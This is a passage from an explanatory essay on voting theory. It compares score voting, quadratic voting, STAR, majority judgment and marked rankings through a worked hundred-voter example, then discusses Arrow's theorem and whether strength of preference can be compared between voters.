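and the candidate with the highest total wins. Hillinger calls this utilitarian voting, and Smith (2000), in *Range voting*, calls it range voting. Score voting is another common name. The table breaks down the totals for both scored electorates in the hundred-voter example.

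| Electorate | Voters | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 (A's supporters) | 400 | 280 | 0 |
| First | 35 (C's supporters) | 0 | 210 | 350 |
| First | 25 (B's supporters) | 50 | 250 | 75 |
| First | Total | 450 | 740 | 425 |
| Second | 40 (A's supporters) | 400 | 40 | 0 |
| Second | 35 (C's supporters) | 0 | 35 | 350 |
| Second | 25 (B's supporters) | 0 | 250 | 225 |
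| Second | Total | 400 | 325 | 575 |

In the second electorate, C wins although 65 of the 100 voters prefer B to C. Each of the 65 scores B only one point above C, while the other 35 score C nine points above B. Advocates of score voting think that the large gains of the 35 should outweigh the small losses of the 65.

Hillinger defends the sum rule with a thought experiment adapted from the economist John Harsanyi. Delegates to a convention choose a voting rule without knowing which voters they will turn out to be. If a delegate is equally likely to be any of the hundred voters, and the scores are utilities, then the expected utility of electing a candidate is that candidate's average score. The averages in the first electorate are 7.4 for B, 4.5 for A and 4.25 for C, so a delegate who wants the highest expected utility would choose a rule that elects B. Plurality would suit a delegate who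 cares only about the chance of getting a favourite, because it elects A, which gives a 40% chance of a 10 but also a 35% chance of a 0.

The scale needs a top and a bottom, because otherwise one dishonest voter could claim an enormous utility and decide the election alone. Smith thinks that if all voters were honest, they should write down their utilities without any limit. Smith's 2000 paper lets voters use any number from −1 to 1. The short reference entry *range voting*, also by Smith, suggests whole numbers from 0 to 9 or 0 to 99, and describes a variant in which voters can write X for "no opinion".

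If an X doesn't count, officials have to compare averages instead of totals, and a little-known candidate can win with a few high scores. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, joins the first electorate. Three voters give D a 10 and the other 97 write X. D wins with an average of 10, ahead of B's 7.4. Officials can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of scores, or by treating an X as a 0, which would leave D with a total of 30 points.

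### Restrictions on how voters use the scale

Hillinger's more basic argument is that other ballots restrict voters for no good reason. Plurality has two scores, 0 and 1, but lets each voter use the 1 only once. With three candidates, the Borda count has the scores 0, 1 and 2, and makes each voter use every score exactly once. Someone sorting sticks by whether they are longer or shorter than a metre wouldn't insist that only one can be longer, and teachers don't have to give thirty students thirty different grades. Removing the restriction from plurality gives approval voting, and then adding more scores gives score voting.

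Germany's Politbarometer survey already asks people to rate politicians from −5 to +5, and they can use any score as often as they like. Hillinger also finds a precedent in the Republic of Venice, which elected its doges by a series of votes and lotteries from 1268 to 1789. In some of its elections, voters could cast one of three balls for each candidate to show favour, opposition or doubt.

A weakness of the comparison with teachers and surveys is that voters want a particular candidate to win, so they have a reason to exaggerate. Teachers usually have no stake in which student comes top, and they often work to a shared marking standard. Making voters use each Borda score only once is a crude restriction, but it stops them from giving a 10 to everyone they can tolerate and a 0 to everyone else.

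### Does a 10 mean the same to everyone?

Ordinalists object that the numbers have no shared unit, and this can change the result even if everyone feels equally strongly. Suppose C's 35 supporters in the second electorate mark strictly and never give anyone more than 4. C's total falls from 575 to 365 and A wins with 400, although no voter's opinion of the candidates has changed.

Hillinger replies that the ballot itself provides the common scale, because every voter has the same highest and lowest score. He adds that no rule can avoid comparing people's gains and losses. Unless a decision is unanimous, some people lose by it, and whoever chooses the rule has at least implicitly judged that the winners' gains matter more. He also argues that Robbins's doubts about comparing satisfaction applied to economists giving policy advice, not to voters reporting their own judgments.

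The common scale gives voters equal power in the sense that each can add at most 10 points to any candidate's total. But it doesn't show that the candidate with the highest total is best for the voters, since the strict markers had the same scale and lost because they used less of it. Hillinger's point about implicit comparisons is stronger, although it supports making some comparison rather than this particular one. Theorists have proved a good deal about what a rule can do with each kind of comparison.

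### Giving every voter the same range

One way to deal with strict and generous markers is to stretch each voter's scores so that the favourite gets 1 and the least-liked candidate gets 0. If a voter's utility for a candidate is u, the adjusted score is

(u − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Adding up these adjusted scores is called relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, prove that it is the only method that satisfies certain weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The proof starts from voters' preferences between lotteries, which give each voter's scores a definite meaning. A score of 0.7 for B means that the voter is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C.

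In the first electorate, the adjustment changes only the scores B's supporters give, from 10, 3 and 2 to 1, 0.125 and 0. B still wins, with 74 points to A's 40 and C's 38.125. The adjustment also solves the problem of the strict markers in the second electorate, where their 4 for C becomes a 1 and C wins with 57.5 points to A's 40.

However, a voter's adjusted scores depend on who else is standing. If A withdraws in the second electorate, A's supporters, who scored B at 1 and C at 0 out of 10, give B an adjusted score of 1. B's supporters still give B 1, but their adjusted score for C falls from 0.9 to 0. B then beats C by 65 to 35, although C won when A was standing. With only two candidates, relative utilitarianism is the same as a majority vote.

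Arrow raised this objection in 1951, with an example in which removing a candidate whom everyone ranks last changes the winner. Hillinger answers that it doesn't apply to a fixed scale, on which voters score each candidate without regard to the others. If voters in the second electorate kept their original scores, C would still beat B by 575 to 325 after A withdrew. Hillinger is right, but a fixed scale brings back the problem of the strict markers. The opening of Dhillon and Mertens's abstract suggests that this conflict is hard to avoid. If we can learn how strongly people prefer x to y only by seeing how they compare both with other options, those options have to matter.

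Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, think that other options should sometimes matter. In an example they take from Pearce, five children must get either x or y. Under x, four of the children get 1,001 toys each, and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we scale each child's utilities from 0 to 1 using only x and y, the four children's tiny preference for x counts as 1 point each, and x wins by 4 to 1. If we also include outcomes in which one of the four dies instead, y gets nearly 5 points and x still gets 4, because 1,000 toys are almost as good as 1,001 when compared with death.

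Peitler and Schlag therefore distinguish two versions of relative utilitarianism. The first sets each person's 0 and 1 by the options on offer, and the second by all the options that could have been on offer. They prove that each version is the only method that meets its own list of conditions, provided there are at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people. The second version gives the sensible answer for the children, and a candidate's withdrawal doesn't affect it. But it would be awkward to use in an election, because someone would have to decide which absent candidates to include, and voters would have to score them.

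### Points from a fixed budget

Officials can also limit each voter's influence with a budget. Cumulative voting limits the sum of a voter's points, while quadratic voting limits the sum of their squares, as MDWiki's *Quadratic voting* explains. If a voter casts v1 votes on the first candidate, v2 on the second and so on, the cost in credits is

v1² + v2² + ... + vm².

Voters can cast negative votes to show opposition. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a voter who casts 4 votes for one option, −3 for another and 1 for a third, which uses 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 credits.

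Under quadratic voting, casting n votes for a candidate uses n² credits, so voters can cast more votes in total by spreading them across several candidates. With 100 credits, a voter could cast 10 votes for A, or 8 for A and 6 for B, since 64 + 36 = 100. Supporting B therefore takes only 2 votes away from A. Under cumulative voting with 10 points, giving B 6 points would leave only 4 for A.

In *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2018) designed a system for a series of yes-or-no decisions. Everyone starts with the same number of credits, or another allocation that people consider fair, and saves unspent credits for later decisions. Suppose a decision's result is worth V credits to a voter, and each extra vote has a probability p of changing it. The voter keeps buying votes while the expected gain from one more, pV, exceeds its price. If v votes cost v² credits, the next one costs about 2v,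 so the voter stops at v = pV/2. The number of votes is therefore proportional to how much the voter cares, and the side with more at stake in total wins.

Other prices don't have this property. Suppose 60 voters would each gain the equivalent of 1 credit from a proposal and 40 would each lose 2, so total losses exceed total gains by 80 to 60. Under quadratic voting, the votes also split 80 to 60 against, and the proposal fails. If v votes cost v³ instead, the number of votes a person buys rises only with the square root of V. The 40 opponents then cast as many votes as about 57 supporters would, and the proposal passes. If the price rises more slowly than v², people with strong feelings have too much power. With a cost of v^1.5, votes rise with the square of V, so 30 voters who would each lose 2 outvote 70 who would each gain 1, even though total gains exceed total losses by 70 to 60. Lalley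 and Weyl prove that only a quadratic price always gives the right result in this model, which assumes that all voters agree on p.

The argument also requires voters to have another use for their credits. Georgescu and colleagues define a version in which each voter has a fixed budget for a single election with several candidates. A voter who hardly cares about the result has no reason to save credits, and may as well spend as many as a voter who cares a great deal. The ballot can still show how a voter's support is divided among the candidates, but not whose stake is larger. Georgescu and colleagues argue that the results for paid votes carry over to large electorates, because each person would want to spend very little. That seems doubtful if the credits are worthless after election day.

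Quadratic voting is also vulnerable to collusion. One voter spends 16 credits to cast 4 votes, but two voters who cast 2 each spend only 8 between them. An organised group can therefore save credits by spreading its votes evenly among its members. Lalley and Weyl themselves advise against using quadratic voting for high-stakes political decisions before people have tried it on a smaller scale.

### Adding a runoff

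Score voting can elect a candidate even when most voters prefer another. Suppose 60 voters score X at 5 and Y at 4, and 40 voters score X at 0 and Y at 5. Y wins by 440 to 300, although 60 voters prefer X. STAR voting prevents this by holding an automatic runoff between the two candidates with the highest totals, which X wins by 60 to 40.

Supporters of STAR hope that the runoff will also make voters use more of the scale. A voter who gives a 5 to both finalists has no influence on which of them wins, so voters have a reason to score their second choice slightly lower. But the runoff makes spoilers possible again, which score voting prevents if voters keep their scores fixed. In the second electorate, C and A are the finalists and C wins. If A withdraws, B takes A's place in the runoff and beats C by 65 to 35, so A is a spoiler. The runoff also can't help a candidate who doesn't reach it,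 even one who would beat each of the others head to head, as B would here.

### Grades in a common language

Balinski and Laraki reject the idea that a grade measures utility. They start from juries that grade wines, figure skaters and pianists. A judge may dislike a wine and still give it a high grade for its merits. The judges need a common language, a set of grades that everyone understands in roughly the same way. For an election, Balinski and Laraki suggest asking whether each candidate would be Exceptional, Accomplished, Capable, Average, Limited or Incompetent in office. Other ballots have used grades from Excellent to To Reject.

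Because such words have no fixed distances between them, Balinski and Laraki conclude that "adding grades is meaningless". Their method, majority judgment, uses the median instead. The table gives an example with five voters.

| Voter | Grade for X | Grade for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (Good) | 10 (Excellent) |
| 2 | 5 (Good) | 10 (Excellent) |
| 3 | 5 (Good) | 4 (Poor) |
| 4 | 0 (To Reject) | 4 (Poor) |
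| 5 | 0 (To Reject) | 4 (Poor) |
| Mean | 3 | 6.4 |
| Median | 5 (Good) | 4 (Poor) |

Y wins under score voting, by 32 points to 15, and X wins under majority judgment. If the ballot contains only the words, an official has to choose the numbers. With 0, 4, 5 and 10, as in the table, Y has the higher total. But if the official makes Poor worth 1 and Good worth 9, X wins by 27 to 23, although the order of the words is unchanged. The medians are Good for X and Poor for Y whichever numbers the official chooses.

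Balinski and Laraki prove a general version of this. They consider methods that give each candidate a final grade based only on that candidate's own grades. The result is independent of how we number the grades only if the method always picks the grade at a fixed rank, such as the highest, the third highest or the middle one.

Supporters of the median give several reasons for preferring it. Francis Galton argued in 1907 that if the final grade is anything other than the median, a majority of voters will think it too high or a majority will think it too low. Positional methods also limit how far a voter can move the final grade by exaggerating. Someone who gave X a 5 in the example can't raise X's median by writing 10 instead, although that would add 5 points to X's total.

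With an even number of voters there are two middle grades, and majority judgment uses the lower one. This favours candidates on whom voters agree. If two judges give one wine a 6 and a 7, and another a 5 and an 8, the first wine wins by 6 to 5. If the higher grade were used, the second wine would win by 8 to 7.

If two candidates have the same median, officials remove one median grade from each and compare the new medians, repeating this until they differ. Suppose P's grades are 7, 7, 9, 10 and 11, and Q's are 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9. Both medians are 9. Once officials remove a 9 from each list, P's lower middle grade is 7 and Q's is 8, so Q wins, even though P has the higher total, 44 to 43. Two candidates can tie only if they have the same set of grades.

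In a large electorate, officials can use a shortcut that nearly always gives the same result. Suppose P and Q both have a median of Good. P has 40% of its grades above Good and 30% below, while Q has 35% above and 45% below. The largest of these four figures decides the result. Here that is Q's 45% below Good, so Q loses.

If we treat the scores in the hundred-voter example as grades, majority judgment elects the same candidates as score voting. In the first electorate, the medians are 7 for B, 3 for C and 2 for A. In the second, they are 9 for C, 1 for B and 0 for A. Strict grading distorts the result less here than under score voting. If C's supporters in the second electorate never give more than 4, C's median falls to 4, but C still wins.

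Balinski and Laraki report a trial at a wine competition near Bordeaux in 2006, where 60 judges tasted 1,247 wines. The usual method was to give points for 14 attributes and add them up. Balinski and Laraki cite evidence that judges worked backwards, first choosing an overall grade and then finding points to match. In the trial, the judges preferred to choose one of five words, from Excellent to Mediocre. But 97% of their grades used only three of the five words, so the scale was less detailed in practice than it looked.

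### Objections to the median

Majority judgment can elect a candidate whom most voters like less than a rival. In the five-voter example, everyone except voter 3 gives Y a higher grade than X, yet X wins. The medians can't reflect this because they don't depend on which grades come from the same voter. If voters 4 and 5 had given Y the two 10s and voters 1 and 2 had given Y a 4, the medians would be the same, but three of the five would prefer X.

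Defenders reply that head-to-head majorities are a poor standard, because they can form cycles and ignore whether voters think a candidate is good or merely less bad. Balinski and Laraki's *Majority Judgment* (2010) argues that their method escapes both Condorcet's paradox and Arrow's by comparing final grades, which can't form a cycle. Defenders also point out that majority judgment agrees with majority rule when two candidates polarise the voters, so that the higher a voter grades one, the lower that voter grades the other. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because four of the five voters would still be happier with Y, and two of them think Y excellent. There is a reason to choose X if the aim is to elect an official whom most voters consider good, but little reason if the aim is to satisfy voters.

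Voters can also get a worse result by voting than by staying at home. Suppose a sixth voter thinks both candidates are dreadful but X slightly less so, and gives X a 1 and Y a 0. X's grades are now 0, 0, 1, 5, 5 and 5, with a lower middle grade of 1. Y's are 0, 4, 4, 4, 10 and 10, with a lower middle grade of 4. Y wins, but X would have won if the sixth voter had stayed at home. The rule for even numbers isn't the only cause, because Y still wins by 4 to 1 if a seventh voter casts the same ballot as the sixth.

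Score voting doesn't have this problem, because a ballot that scores X above Y always helps X against Y. Defenders of the median can reply that the sixth voter mainly said that both candidates are bad, and that X's final grade fell because support for X was more fragile. They can also note that the same paradox affects instant-runoff voting and, with four or more candidates, every Condorcet method. Still, the result is awkward for a method that aims to respect each voter's judgment, and its rarity may not reassure the voters it affects.

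Majority judgment also needs a weaker version of the assumption that causes problems for score voting. Good has to mean roughly the same to every voter, though the step from Poor to Good doesn't have to be as large as the step from Good to Excellent. Balinski and Laraki accept this requirement. They prove that if each voter could use the grades in their own way, no method of combining them would give consistent results, and they see this as the real lesson of Arrow's theorem. They leave open how to find a common language for elections, and expect the choice of words to affect how people vote.

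### Ranking with marked strong preferences

A voter who finds it hard to choose between giving a candidate a 6 or a 7 may still know that one gap between candidates is much larger than the others. Kahng, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Voting with Preference Intensities*, propose a ballot on which voters rank the candidates and mark any strong preference between neighbours in the ranking. In their example, a group is choosing among restaurants a, b, c and d. Meera is a vegetarian, and a and c have few vegetarian dishes, so she writes b > d >> c > a, where >> marks her strong preference for d over c.

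Kahng and colleagues choose a number α between 0 and 1 and call a preference strong if the voter's utility for the less preferred candidate is at most α times their utility for the preferred one. The next table applies this definition to the hundred-voter example with α = 1/2.

| Voters | First electorate | Second electorate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | A > B >> C | A >> B >> C |
| 35 | C > B >> A | C >> B >> A |
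| 25 | B >> C > A | B > C >> A |

The marked rankings distinguish the two electorates, but plain rankings can't. With five candidates, a voter can fill in a marked ranking in 1,920 ways (10.9 bits), far more than the number of strict rankings but far fewer than the number of ways to score the candidates from 0 to 10.

But marks can't always identify the candidate with the highest total score. Suppose A's and C's supporters in the second electorate scored B at 5 instead of 1. They would mark their ballots the same way, because 5 is half of 10 and 0 is less than half of 5. B would then have the highest total instead of C, with 625 points to C's 575.

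It also isn't obvious how to count the marks. One could adapt the Borda count so that points drop more steeply at a double sign, but Kahng and colleagues see no natural way to choose how steep the drop should be. They instead look for rules that limit the worst-case loss of utility. Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, but define a strong preference by a voter's distance from each candidate.

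The meaning of a blank depends on the instructions. If voters must mark every strong preference, a single sign shows that the gap is small. If marking is optional, a single sign may also represent a large gap that the voter chose not to mark.

Whether a preference counts as strong also depends on where the scale starts. If we add 10 to all of a voter's utilities, 10, 7 and 0 become 20, 17 and 10. The differences between candidates stay the same, but the drop from B to C no longer counts as strong, since 10 is more than half of 17. Voters can avoid this calculation by marking any gap that feels large, but the same gap may then feel large to one voter and small to another, just as with scores.

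## Whether strength of preference can be compared between voters

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, because Arrow thought that comparing one voter's strength of preference with another's was meaningless. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that knowing how strongly each voter feels isn't enough to escape the theorem unless those strengths can also be compared between voters.

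### Arrow's conditions

Arrow studied rules that turn voters' rankings, which may include ties, into a collective ordering of all the candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for such a rule:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of rankings. With three voters and three candidates, there are 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations.
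- **Social ordering.** The result is always an ordering, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every voter prefers one candidate to another, that candidate comes higher in the collective ordering.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No voter's strict preferences prevail in every case, whatever the others want.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective order of two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two.

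Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five if there are at least three candidates.

Different rules fail different conditions. Head-to-head majorities don't always produce an ordering. In the first electorate of the hundred-voter example, they form a cycle if C's 35 supporters move A from third place to second. The Borda count still produces an ordering after this change, but it violates independence. C led A by 95 points to 80 before the change, and A leads C by 115 to 95 after it, although no voter has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

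### Why the conditions conflict

*Dictatorial profiles* (Bonifacio 2026) gives a short proof for rankings without ties. One step shows that the collective ordering must match at least one voter's ranking. Suppose a rule produces the ordering A, B, C, but no voter submitted that ranking. Every voter must then rank B above A, C above B, or both. The next table shows a new ballot for each voter.

| What the voter thinks | New ballot |
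|---|---|
| B is better than A and C | B, C, A |
| B is worse than A and C | C, A, B |
| C is better than B, and B is better than A | C, B, A |

Nobody has changed their order of A and B, or of B and C. By independence, the rule must still put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. But every voter now ranks C above A, so the rule violates weak Pareto.

Another, older argument can finish the proof by showing that the same voter must always prevail. A group is decisive if its side wins whenever its members agree about two candidates and everyone else takes the opposite view. Weak Pareto makes the group of all voters decisive. Now suppose a decisive group is split into two parts and people vote as follows.

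| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of the group | A, B, C |
| Second part of the group | B, C, A |
| Everyone else | C, A, B |

The collective ordering must match one of these rankings. It can't be C, A, B, because the whole decisive group prefers B to C. If it is A, B, C, the first part of the group has put A above C against everyone else's wishes. If it is B, C, A, the second part of the group has put B above A against everyone else's wishes.

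A group that wins one such contest is decisive. Suppose a group can put A above C against everyone else. If its members rank the candidates A, C, B and everyone else ranks them C, B, A, then A comes above C, and C comes above B by weak Pareto. So A comes above B, although everyone outside the group prefers B to A. Similar steps cover every other pair. We can therefore keep splitting decisive groups until one has a single member. Using a third candidate again, we can show that this voter also prevails when some of the others agree, and so is a dictator.

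### How reasonable the conditions are

Despite the theorem, head-to-head majorities can still produce an ordering in some elections. In the original version of the first electorate, they give the ordering B, C, A. The voters' rankings fit a line from A through B to C, like the left-to-right line described earlier. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, showed in 1948 that majorities always produce an ordering for such "single-peaked" rankings if the number of voters is odd. But officials have to choose a rule before they know whether voters' rankings will fit this pattern.

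Independence is the most disputed condition. Arrow defended it with the example of a candidate who dies after polling, arguing that the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this example seems to illustrate a different condition, because it removes a candidate while opinions stay the same, whereas independence concerns two sets of opinions about the same candidates. Independence also excludes information that many people would consider relevant. In the US presidential election of 2000, it would require that the collective ranking of Bush and Gore not depend on what voters thought of Nader, who was on the ballot.

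Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, argues that someone who cares about voters' welfare but knows only their rankings should violate independence, because the positions of other candidates are evidence of how strongly a voter prefers A to B. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, similarly defends Borda's equal steps as a sensible estimate of preference strength when only rankings are known. Similar candidates can distort that estimate, so these arguments support violating independence more than they support any particular set of points.

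### Utilities without a common scale

In 1970 Sen considered rules that use voters' utilities instead of their rankings. For these rules, independence requires the collective order of two candidates to depend only on voters' utilities for those two. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility remains if the utilities are cardinal but each voter has a private scale. On a private scale, we can replace a voter's utilities u with au + b, using any positive a and any b for that voter, without losing information, so a rule must give the same result before and after the replacement.

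Independence leaves the rule with only two numbers from each voter when it compares two candidates. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, show that changing the scale can turn any two different utilities into any other two in the same order. For example, if a voter's utilities are 7 for B and 10 for A, multiplying by 33 and subtracting 230 makes them 1 and 100. The gap grows from 3 to 99, but on a private scale the two pairs contain the same information. The rule can therefore use only the fact that the voter prefers A, which a ranking would also show.

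A third candidate, C, would make the gap between A and B more informative, because we could say that the voter's step from B to A is, for instance, half as large as the step from C to B. But independence prevents the rule from using C to order A and B.

### What each kind of comparison permits

There are two main ways to compare voters' utilities. Comparing levels means judging whether one voter is better off with B than another is. Comparing differences means judging whether one voter would gain more from replacing B with C than another would lose.

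Sen (2011) notes in *The Informational Basis of Social Choice* that every procedure uses some kinds of information and ignores others. The next table applies this to utilities. The second column lists the changes to utilities that must not affect the result, where φ is any function that preserves order and a is positive. A subscript i means the change can differ between voters. The last column lists the rules that remain if we keep Arrow's other conditions.

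| Utilities | Changes that must not affect the result | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, nothing comparable | φᵢ(u) | Dictatorship |
| Cardinal, nothing comparable | aᵢu + bᵢ | Dictatorship |
| Ordinal, levels comparable | φ(u) | Rules based on one voter's level, such as the worst-off or median voter's |
| Cardinal, differences comparable | au + bᵢ | Weighted sums, or the plain sum if all voters count equally |
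| Cardinal, levels and differences comparable | au + b | Plain sums, worst-off rules and some others |
| Ordinal, with a common zero | φᵢ(u), where φᵢ(0) = 0 | Rules that count voters below zero, among others |

Roberts credits the result about weighted sums to d'Aspremont and Gevers, who published it in 1977. Roberts showed in earlier work that when utility levels can be compared between voters, the rule must score each candidate by one voter's utility. If the rule treats all voters alike, that voter must be the one at a particular position in the order of utilities, such as lowest or middle. If worse-off voters must also count at least as much as better-off ones, that voter must be the worst-off.

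This choice changes the winner in the second electorate of the hundred-voter example. C has the highest total utility, because 35 large gains outweigh 65 small losses. But the worst-off voters have a utility of 1 if B wins and 0 if A or C wins, so a worst-off rule elects B, who has the lowest total. B would still win however much C's supporters stood to gain.

Sums and medians also differ in that only medians require levels of utility to be comparable between voters. Suppose each of A's supporters in the second electorate is 9 points happier than we thought, whoever wins. Their utilities are then 19 for A, 10 for B and 9 for C. Every candidate's total rises by 360, so C still has the highest total. But B's median rises from 1 to 10 while C's stays at 9, so a median rule now elects B.

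If both levels and differences are comparable, more rules are possible, but a few more conditions reduce them to two types. In 1978 Deschamps and Gevers required a rule to treat voters alike, to count a gain for some as an improvement if nobody loses, not to favour the best-off in every conflict, and to ignore voters who are indifferent between all the candidates. Any such rule either ranks candidates by the sum of voters' utilities, except perhaps when sums tie, or ranks them by the utility of the worst-off voter, using the next worst-off to break ties.

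Approval voting fits the last row of the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a rule that ranks one candidate above another if fewer voters have a utility below zero for that candidate, with one fixed voter breaking ties. If voters approve of every candidate at zero or above, this is approval voting with a tie-breaker. Without the tie-breaker, two candidates whom everyone approves of would tie even if every voter preferred the same one, which would violate weak Pareto. The rule requires zero to mark the same standard of acceptability for every voter, but it doesn't require utility levels or differences to be comparable in general.

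### Whether rated ballots are exempt from Arrow's theorem

Supporters of rated ballots often say that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to these ballots, and they are right if we look only at the scores. Score voting orders the candidates for any set of scores and has no dictator. If every voter scores B above C, B has the higher total, and the order of B and C depends only on the scores for those two. Arrow accepted in a 2012 interview that asking voters whether each candidate is good or bad is a possibility "not included in my theorem".

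Voters may choose their scores for B and C partly by comparing them with A. In the second electorate, C still beats B by 575 to 325 if A withdraws and nobody changes a score. But some voters may change their scores, giving 10 to whichever of the two remaining candidates they prefer and 0 to the other.

| Voters who stretch their scores | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 325 | 575 | C |
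| C's supporters | 290 | 575 | C |
| B's supporters | 325 | 350 | C |
| A's supporters | 685 | 575 | B |
| Everyone | 650 | 350 | B |

Most of the change comes from A's supporters, who had given B only 1 point when A was standing. If 28 of these 40 voters stretch their scores and nobody else does, B wins by 577 to 575.

C wins if A dies after polling, as in Arrow's example, because voters have already cast their ballots. If A withdraws before polling, the result depends on how voters use the scale.

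The same problem can arise with all three candidates still on the ballot, which is a more exact test of independence. Suppose a scandal breaks before polling and A's 40 supporters now consider A as bad as C, but their opinions of B and C haven't changed. If they still give B a 1, C stays ahead of B by 575 to 325. If they always give their favourite a 10, they now give it to B, who moves ahead of C by 685 to 575. The rule still satisfies independence for scores, because B's scores have changed, but the collective order of B and C has then reversed without anyone changing their mind about either.

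Rated ballots escape Arrow's theorem in practice only if voters use fixed scales, on which a 10 means more than "the best candidate standing". Officials can't check this from the ballots. If a voter's score for B rises from 1 to 10, the voter may have come to like B or may just be using the scale differently. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, find the same ambiguity in Sen's framework, which doesn't distinguish a change in someone's well-being from a change in the scale used to measure it. They propose recording the scale explicitly.

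Roberts points out that even a fixed scale depends on comparisons with other options. Suppose we know only that each of C's 35 supporters would gain more from replacing B with C than any of the other 65 voters would lose. If each gain is 9 points and each loss is 1 point, the total gain is larger, at 315 points to 65. But if each gain is only 1.5 points, the total loss is larger, at 65 points to 52.5. To find out how many times larger the gains are than the losses, we have to measure both against something else, such as gains and losses involving other candidates.

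Roberts proves that if a rule can use only the order of voters' gains and losses between the two candidates being compared, Arrow's conditions force it to add up the utilities of two particular voters and ignore everyone else. So even a scale that stays fixed when a candidate withdraws gets its meaning from "irrelevant" options, real or imagined. Relying on those options seems reasonable if it makes the scale useful, but it weakens the claim that ratings satisfy independence without giving anything up.

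### Scores as equal influence

Cardinalists, who favour numerical scores, can reply that a score doesn't have to measure welfare, because the common scale gives every voter equal influence. Plurality also counts every cross equally, however much the result matters to the voter. On this view, the 65 voters who prefer B to C in the second electorate can't complain that C wins, because each scored B only one point above C when they could have put ten points between them.

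*A welfarist critique of social choice theory* (Lehtinen, 2015) similarly separates voting rules from comparisons of welfare. Officials only process ballots, and voters with different utilities can cast the same ballots. Lehtinen concludes that comparisons between people are part of how we describe voters, not part of the voting rule. Theorists can use one set of assumptions about voters' utilities to judge the winners under every rule, so doubts about these assumptions don't count against score voting in particular. This conflicts with Hillinger's claim that every rule makes an implicit comparison, although both think total utility is the right standard for judging a result.

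Treating scores as influence answers the objection that adding them is meaningless, because officials are then just adding votes. But it creates two problems for score voting. First, Hillinger's delegates, who don't know which voters they will be, have a reason to choose the highest total only if the scores measure utility. Second, single-mark and ranked ballots can also give voters equal influence, so equal influence is not a reason to prefer score voting.

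The second problem is that voters who regard points as influence have little reason to leave any unused. After A withdraws, they should give 10 to the candidate they prefer and 0 to the other, and B then beats C by 650 to 350. The exemption from Arrow's theorem required fixed scales, but voters who think of points this way have a reason to stretch theirs. A cardinalist can accept that, since the result is a majority vote, but then can't also claim that A's withdrawal makes no difference.

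### Grades with a shared meaning

Balinski and Laraki reply that a shared language can provide the comparable levels required to use medians. If everyone uses "Good" for the same standard, a voter who thinks B is good has no reason to change that grade when A withdraws.

Morreau's *Grading in Groups* examines what happens when graders use different standards. In one example, Jack and Jill each take two tests. Mr. Easy gives a B for marks as low as 60%. Ms. Measly requires at least 85% for a B, and can give a D for marks as high as 65%.

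| Grader | Jack | Jill |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. Easy | 63%, B | 89%, B |
| Ms. Measly | 88%, B | 64%, D |

Someone who sees only the grades would choose Jack, because he has two Bs and Jill has a B and a D. But Jill has the higher average mark, 76.5% to Jack's 75.5%. If the graders compared their marks, they might well prefer her.

Morreau shows that when graders share the same thresholds between grades, and those thresholds are known, a rule for combining grades can meet versions of Arrow's conditions and reliably reflect the graders' underlying opinions. If nobody knows anything about the thresholds, no rule can do both, given some plausible assumptions. Elections presumably fall between these extremes.

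Careful definitions can bring voters' thresholds closer together, but phrases such as "very good" also mean different things to different people. An organisation that grades politicians only on how often they vote its way could set exact percentages for each grade. No official could set such exact thresholds for voters, because they judge candidates on many qualities and weigh those qualities differently.

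The exemption for grades also depends on voters keeping to the standard. If A's supporters in the second electorate raise B from 1 to 10 after A withdraws, B's median becomes 10 and B beats C, whose median is 9. Asking voters how good each candidate would be in office might discourage this more than asking for a bare number, but that depends on how voters use the ballots.

### What ordinalists can answer, and rough comparisons

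Ordinalists can answer both replies by pointing out that equal scales and common words don't show that two voters who write the same thing feel or believe the same thing. A ranking avoids the problem because it asks each voter only to compare candidates with one another. The objection is a good answer to anyone who claims that the highest total or median identifies the best candidate. It is less persuasive as an argument for ranked ballots, since Arrow's theorem still applies to them. Ordinalists have to accept cycles or give up another condition, usually independence, which means third candidates can affect their results too.

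Roberts distinguishes the view that comparisons of voters' strength of preference are meaningless from the view that they are meaningful but we lack the information to make them. Sen took the second view and thought that rough comparisons are often possible. In his example, we can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans together lost.

Sen's method allows a range of possible weights for different people and ranks two options only if every set of weights in the range puts them in the same order. The next table applies it to the hundred-voter example, treating each voter's scores as utilities on that voter's own scale. The last column shows how much weight a loser's point would need, as a multiple of a gainer's, to reverse the result.

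| Choice | Total gains | Total losses | Weight needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First electorate, B instead of A | 410 | 120 | 3.4 |
| First electorate, B instead of C | 455 | 140 | 3.25 |
| Second electorate, C instead of B | 315 | 65 | 4.8 |
| Second electorate, C instead of A | 575 | 400 | 1.4 |

If we are sure that nobody's points should count more than twice as much as anyone else's, B is the best candidate in the first electorate. In the second, C is better than B, but we can't say whether C is better than A. The ballots don't provide the limit of two, so it would have to come from other evidence or from a moral judgment about how far to treat people as alike. An election has to produce a winner, so officials would need another rule for cases like the second electorate, where rough comparisons don't settle the result.

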